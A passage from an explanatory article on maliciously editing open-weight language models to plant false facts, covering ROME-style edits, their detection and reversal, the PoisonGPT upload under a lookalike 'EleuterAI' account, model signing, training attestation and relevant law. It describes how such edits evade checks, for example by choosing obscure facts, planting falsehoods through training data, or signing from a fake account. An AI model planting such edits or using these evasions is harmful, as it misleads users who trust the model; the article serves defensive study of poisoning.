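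Knowing the planted answer, such as "Paris", also does not reveal the rest of the planted fact, such as which building or person the edit moved there. A separate classifier was used to identify the relation from the edited matrix. Choosing among 30 relations, it was right 65% of the time on GPT2-XL but only 27% on Llama-3-8B.

The tracer examines a suspect matrix without using the original, but it was trained on 600 edits to the same base model. Anyone who can make such examples probably has a clean copy of the model and could compare the weights directly. Tracing would be most useful when the publisher has also fine-tuned the whole model, because direct comparison is then hard to interpret. However, these experiments used edited models with no other changes.

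### Reversing edits

The same work offers a way to undo an edit without knowing what it changed. Singular value decomposition writes the edited matrix W′ as a sum:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The singular values σ give the sizes of these rank-one terms, from largest to smallest. ROME's rank-one update is large, so much of it should end up in the first few terms. The method drops the first k terms, adds up the rest and puts the result back into the model.

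This method removes what an edit added more reliably than it restores what was there before. Suppose the original matrix is the 3-by-3 identity and an edit adds 9 to its top-left entry, so that the diagonal becomes 10, 1, 1. Dropping the largest term, the 10, leaves 0, 1, 1, which removes the edit but also the original 1. In a real matrix with thousands of dimensions, losing a few directions may do little harm.

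The results for 310 single ROME edits fit this pattern. The researchers counted an answer as restored if it began with the same token as the unedited model's answer.

| Model | Terms dropped | Original answer restored | Planted answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

In GPT2-XL, the first term alone had almost the same direction as the edit (a cosine similarity of 0.98). In Llama-3-8B, the edit was spread over several terms, so dropping one restored only 5% of the answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, a planted claim that Nissan created the BMW 5 Series remained after the procedure. The table uses the best k for each model. The researchers could identify it only because they had the original answers, so someone trying to remove edits from a suspect downloaded model would have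 to guess k.

Reversal did not seem to harm Llama-3-8B, which scored about the same on six language and knowledge tests as before the procedure. Other editing methods were harder to undo. For single MEMIT edits, the best result was 55% on Qwen2.5-7B and 75% on Mistral-7B. Reversing AlphaEdit edits required dropping 475 terms on GPT2-XL to restore 81% of answers, and 2,162 on Llama-3-8B to restore 64%. Mao and colleagues' *EditRisk-Bench* likewise found current detection and reversal methods limited.

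Dropping terms can also help show whether someone has edited a matrix. The researchers varied k from 0 to 15 and counted how many different continuations the model produced for each of 100 snippets of Wikipedia text. For GPT-J, the average was 1.4 with the original weights and 2.5 with edited ones. For Llama-3-8B, it was 1.4 and 1.8. The test is attractive for screening because it requires neither suspect facts nor the original weights, but these averages don't show how often it would wrongly flag an unedited matrix.

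#### Undoing only the harmful edits

Removing every edit also removes the useful ones, so Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to reverse only chosen edits. Their method keeps the largest terms of the decomposition but learns which entries within them to shrink. Because the original model is unavailable, the method uses the output of a model with all edits reversed as its target for the chosen facts.

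In one experiment, researchers made 100 edits to a model and then reversed 50 of them. With ROME edits from CounterFact on Llama-3-8B, the model's answers matched the original model's for 76% of the reversed facts, and it kept its edited answers for 84% of the other 50. Full reversal preserved only 31% of those other edits. Results were worse for MEMIT's multi-layer edits on the same model, where answers matched the original model's for 59% of the reversed facts and 55% of the other edits survived.

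Simply editing the chosen facts back was a strong alternative. It preserved more of the other edits on CounterFact, though usually fewer on zsRE. Both approaches assume that someone has already identified the harmful edits, and Jiang and colleagues did not test either one on a detector's list that contained mistakes.

### Screening a whole hosting site

A detector that works well in an experiment can still be of little use for screening a large collection of models. Baser and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted over 395,000 open-weight text-generation checkpoints (saved versions of models) in August 2026. If 1 in 10,000 of them carried a malicious edit, and a detector caught 95% of those but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would flag about 38 malicious checkpoints and more than 19,700 others. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

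About 40 checkpoints would then be malicious, and the detector would catch 38. It would also flag nearly 19,750 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 500 would be right. On a test set with equal numbers of edited and unedited models, the same detector would have an F1 of 95%. The next table shows the result under other assumptions, with the detection rate held at 95%.

| Assumed share maliciously edited | Assumed false-alarm rate | True hits | All flags | Flags that are right |
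|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 38 | 19,800 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 38 | 430 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 3,750 | 23,300 | 16% |

Even these figures may overstate how well detection works, because most of the detectors judge single facts and not whole models. If an inspector checks 1,000 facts in a clean model and the false-alarm rate is 5%, about 50 of them will look edited. Treating every model with a flagged fact as suspicious would therefore cast suspicion on almost every model, including clean ones.

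Correctly detecting an edit also does not establish bad intent, since many edits are legitimate updates. *LLM Forensics*, a project that the software company Red Hat began with Brno University of Technology in 2025, aims to find traces of ROME-style edits and distinguish malicious edits from benign ones. Its project page reports no results.

Detection is more practical for an organisation that examines one model before using it. A hospital could test a few hundred medical facts, look up every flagged answer in a reference work and reject the model if it found a pattern. The number of false alarms would be small enough for people to check.

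### Making models harder to edit

All these methods are used after someone has edited a model. Youssef and colleagues also call for research into tamper-resistant models, in which unauthorised edits would either fail or damage the model. One proposal is a model that only the holder of a private key can edit, so that its developer could still correct it.

Weights are numbers in a file that anyone with a copy can overwrite, so such a key could not work like a password. Training would instead have to arrange the weights so that changes made without the key do visible harm.

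Preventing edits is difficult because ROME's formula has a solution for any weight matrix and any nonzero key. A developer could try to make edits harm the model's other knowledge, for example by training the model so that the keys of different subjects overlap heavily and changing one fact disturbs many others. But a model has to distinguish between subjects to answer questions about them, so this training might damage the model even if nobody edits it.

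Work on tamper-resistant training has mostly addressed a different attack, in which someone fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards. Researchers simulate such attacks during training and adjust the weights so that the safeguards survive. A defence that works against fine-tuning may not work against ROME, which calculates its weight change from a formula rather than through many small training steps. The attacker also has an advantage because the developer must choose a defence before release, after which the attacker can try different methods in private and publish only a copy that works.

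An attacker can still plant a falsehood in a protected model if it allows fine-tuning, as Chen and colleagues did by training a single layer of Llama-3-8B. Blocking fine-tuning too would remove a main reason for using open-weight models. Even a ban on outside edits alone would mean that a company could no longer correct a product fact or erase a customer's details without asking the key holder. Retrieval could replace many factual corrections, but it cannot remove personal data from the weights.

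An attacker could also avoid protected models, because open-weight models that people have already downloaded will stay in circulation and developers cannot add protection to those copies. Supporters can reply that a defence is still useful if it makes attacks harder without stopping all of them. This reply is most convincing for well-known model families, because an attacker benefits from a trusted name. If the newest models under that name resisted editing, the attacker would have to offer an older version or persuade people to try a less familiar model.

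## Evidence from model distribution: a planted model, signatures, provenance and disclosure

An edited model can only do harm if people download it or use something built on it. In *PoisonGPT* (July 2023), Huynh and Hardouin described how they had uploaded an edited model to Hugging Face. Both worked at Mithril Security, a startup developing a tool for proving where models come from.

### PoisonGPT

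Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to edit GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model by the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They then uploaded the edited model under the account name "EleuterAI", which omits the "h" in the group's real name.

They reported that the edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark was within 0.1 percentage points of the original's, and took this as evidence that the edit was hard to notice. The evidence is weak because ToxiGen concerns toxic language, and there is little reason to expect a false belief about the moon landing to affect the score. Chen and colleagues' later tests of knowledge and reasoning support the claim better.

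The demonstration also gives little evidence of whether such an upload would fool anyone. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its real account, so the fake one relied on users getting the name wrong. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reported over 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled the model for violating its terms of service. Huynh told Vice that the downloaders probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it, and that people were very unlikely to have dropped the "h" by accident. The fake page carried a warning that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI, but it did not mention the edit.

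Mithril Security had a commercial interest in the result, because the same post invited readers to join the waiting list for its provenance tool, AICert. Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, told Vice that the framing served as an advertisement. But she agreed that provenance was a key issue and that existing ways of examining models could miss critical behaviour.

A few test questions could have exposed this edit. Anyone who asked the model who first walked on the moon would have seen the false answer. Since ROME's edits work in one direction, the model might still have described Neil Armstrong correctly, which would have given a tester a contradiction to investigate. Such questions work for famous facts, but an attacker can choose a fact that testers are unlikely to ask about.

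### How many people an edited model could reach

One objection to the concern is that most people use proprietary models such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose developers control the weights. Youssef and colleagues accept that most people do, but reply that those who run open models, such as journalists, may pass on false output without checking it. They add that an employee with access to the weights could edit a proprietary model too.

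Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, writes that lower costs, data privacy and greater control are leading businesses to adopt open models, while many organisations leave the risks unaddressed. This is a commentator's assessment and not a count of users. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, reports that Chinese models make up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, but this share does not measure how many people use open models.

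*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study of licensing, covered 1.92 million models on Hugging Face. Only 7.7% of them had received even one "like", so an edited model that an attacker uploaded from an unknown account would probably attract little notice.

A malicious edit is more likely to spread through popular models that build on other people's work. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two steps removed from an original, such as a fine-tuned version of a fine-tuned version. Each step gives another publisher a chance to add an edit, which later publishers may pass on without knowing. Download counts also leave out people who use a model through a company's product, and there may be many of them. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that a typical malicious upload would do much harm, but a weaker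 reason to doubt the harm from a model that others build on.

### Signing model files

Model signing lets a downloader check whether files have changed since a named party signed them. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It works as follows:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file, including the weights and configuration. A hash is a short string calculated from the file's contents, and changing even one weight produces a different hash.
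2. The software puts all the hashes in a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the signature in a separate file.
4. The downloader's software checks the signature with the matching public key or certificate, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), published by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, advises downloaders to decide whether they trust the signer before checking the files. It also recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training, because an insider could alter it before publication.

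NVIDIA, an early adopter of model signing, reports in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets, signed models automatically during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account.

Hugging Face matters most here because so many people share modified models on it. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (April 2025) that neither Kaggle nor Hugging Face gave any indication that an uploaded model matched what its developers had meant to train. An OMS signature is a separate file, so publishers can place one beside their model on any host, but it protects only downloaders who check it.

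#### What a signature would catch

If EleutherAI had signed GPT-J and an intruder then applied the Gagarin edit to the copy on Hugging Face, the edited file's hash would no longer match the manifest, and the check would fail. Intruders are a realistic concern for a hosting company. Stan's article is also about a break-in at Hugging Face, though a break-in does not necessarily change any weights.

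The lookalike account is harder to catch. "EleuterAI" could sign its own upload, and the signature would be valid for "EleuterAI". To check a model signed through Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to online accounts, the user has to enter the expected signer's identity. The check will fail if they enter the real EleutherAI's identity, but it will succeed if they copy the identity from the fake page.

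Signing does not reveal an edit that a publisher secretly makes before signing the model. The news-summarising model in Youssef and colleagues' example would pass every signature check, because its files are exactly what the publisher meant to release. If somebody later found the edit, the signature would connect the file to the publisher. That might deter a company with a reputation to protect, but not an attacker who can open another account.

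Stolen accounts cause a similar problem when a platform signs uploads automatically. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes this weakness in ordinary software, where a release uploaded with a stolen access token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one. Some Linux distributions build programs from source code themselves, so they don't have to rely on the uploader's finished file. A model host could do the same only by repeating the training, which would usually be far too expensive.

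#### Quantized and merged copies

Many people download altered versions of a model. Quantization stores the weights with less precision to save memory, and merging combines the weights of several models. Both produce new files with new hashes, so the original signature no longer applies, even if the person who altered the model was honest. CoSAI therefore calls for a new signature whenever someone retrains, fine-tunes, distils, quantizes or otherwise alters a model.

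The new signature identifies who made the copy, but it doesn't show that they did only what they claimed. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a more informative record for quantized models, which would list the hashes of the original and the copy, the conversion tool, and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. An unusually large error in one layer could be a sign of tampering.

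A dishonest publisher could invent the error figures, so the record is most useful to someone who has the original and can recalculate them. That person could also repeat the conversion and compare the files, which takes much less computation than repeating the training. Sharif's proposal was an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it expired in October 2026.

### Linking weights to their training

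Catching a dishonest publisher requires evidence of how they produced the weights. A publisher can sign a statement that a model came from certain data and code, but the downloader still has to trust that the statement is true. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, add that claims about training are rarely tied cryptographically to the files they describe, so the claims are hard to enforce.

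Repeating the training is not a reliable check either, because randomness in the hardware and software can produce different weights from the same code and data. A mismatch would therefore not prove dishonesty. The alternative is to record the training while it happens.

AICert, the tool that Mithril Security was promoting with PoisonGPT, does this for fine-tuning. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presented a working prototype developed with the non-profit Future of Life Institute. It relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that can record what software a computer has started and sign that record.

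AICert runs fine-tuning on a rented machine with a known operating system. When the machine starts, the TPM records hashes of the firmware and system files, and the user's software compares them with the expected values. The user specifies exact versions of the starting model and the dataset. During training, the program has no outside connection, so it cannot fetch a different model. At the end, the TPM signs a certificate that ties the hashes of these inputs to the finished weights.

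This would make several versions of the news-summary attack harder. If the publisher edited the model after training, the model's hash would not match the certificate. If they edited the starting model, the certificate would show that they had not started from the official release. They could also put the edit in the training code, but someone who read the code could find it. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) likewise concludes that manual changes to a model's parameters cannot pass an audit covering both training data and code.

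A publisher could still plant the falsehood through the training data. The certificate would correctly identify the dataset, but somebody would have to find the false articles in it. Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023) acknowledges that the tool does not check code or data for threats.

*Adversarial Multiplicity* describes a way to manipulate a model that is even harder to detect. A developer trains many versions and publishes the one whose biases they like. Nobody has altered any weights by hand, and retraining the chosen version from the same code and data would reveal nothing wrong. Auditors could detect this if developers had to register in advance how they would choose a model. The method suits broad biases better than narrow falsehoods, because an attacker would probably have to train a great many versions before one happened to contain a particular falsehood.

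#### Present state and costs

AICert remains a prototype. In 2024, it worked only for fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud with publicly available data, and no outside party had audited it. An index of open-source projects last copied AICert's code page in May 2025. At that point, the latest code change was from June 2024, and the page carried a warning against using AICert in production.

Mithril Security claims that AICert does not slow training down. The main drawbacks are that publishers have to use a supported machine and fix their inputs in advance, and that outsiders can inspect the data only if the publisher releases it. Users also have to trust the hardware, the cloud company and AICert's own software.

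Hardware checks can also control where a model runs. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such system, though its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. The system could help a company guard private weights, but it doesn't show how those weights were trained, and it is of little use for models that anyone is meant to run.

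Instead of relying on trusted hardware, a publisher could in principle prove mathematically that a particular fine-tuning procedure produced the weights, and could do so without revealing the data. But generating such a proof generally takes far more computation than the training, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

### Declaring edits

Youssef and colleagues also propose a voluntary "Edit Declaration Badge". Publishers would disclose the editing methods they used and the facts they changed, and hosting platforms would reward them with the badge and a prominent place in curated collections.

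Attackers will not declare malicious edits, but the badge could still help if honest publishers used it so widely that a missing declaration looked suspicious. That is unlikely without stronger incentives, given how little publishers disclose now. In the data from *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, publishers named the base model for only 29.6% of models on Hugging Face and the training datasets for 7.1%. If edit declarations were equally rare, a missing badge would give little reason for suspicion.

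An attacker could also declare ten harmless edits, leave out an eleventh and still receive the badge, so platforms would need to check declarations. The weight comparison that Sun and colleagues developed could reveal the eleventh edit if the auditor had the original model and the publisher had made no other changes to those weights.

Edits are easier to document than training. A publisher could release the two vectors that make up a ROME edit, along with the hash of the original model. Anyone could then apply the edit to the original and check whether the result matched the published weights. A match would prove that there were no other edits, but not that the content of the declared edit was true.

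*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) develops a similar idea for a model that several parties edit together. Each party signs its edit and briefly explains its purpose, and the system adds the edit to a permanent log. The current model depends only on the starting model and the edits in force, so withdrawing an edit restores exactly the model that would have existed without it. This works because the accepted edits change separate parts of the model. ROME edits to the same matrix can interfere with one another, so removing one later would be harder.

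Public declarations would be a bad way to document privacy edits, since a list of the facts a developer removed could reveal the personal data. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* offers a partial solution in which parties publish a cryptographic commitment to their supporting records. The commitment fixes the contents without revealing them, and the parties open it to the reviewing body only if there is a dispute.

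#### Publishing research on attacks

Researchers also have to decide how much to disclose about attacks. Huynh and Hardouin published the code for their edit and uploaded the edited model. They had contacted Hugging Face beforehand but did not mention the planned upload. Huynh defended this to Vice, saying that the model was not very powerful and differed from the original only in the moon-landing fact, but added that more coordination could have been useful.

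Sun and colleagues also released the code for their method, despite the risk to privacy edits, and published a defence alongside it. Releasing code lets other researchers check the results and gives auditors a tool. Withholding the PoisonGPT code would have achieved little, because ROME was already public. The case for uploading a working malicious model under a misleading name is much weaker, because Huynh and Hardouin could have shown the same edit under their company's own name, where they later told readers to find it.

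### What the law requires

The most relevant laws mostly place duties on people other than those who distribute edited models. Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour, including by tampering with pre-trained components. This duty would apply to a company that sells loan-scoring software built on a downloaded model, but not to a person who merely republished that model with an edit.

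The Act also has rules for providers of general-purpose models, and someone who modifies such a model can become a provider. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. An edit that takes minutes on one graphics card falls far below that threshold, even if it is harmful.

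US state laws on frontier models, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, focus on companies that develop the models trained with the most computing power. They would not normally cover an individual who republishes an edited model with 8 billion parameters. That person might still break fraud or defamation laws, depending on what they planted and why, but those laws apply after the harm has occurred, and enforcing them requires identifying the publisher.
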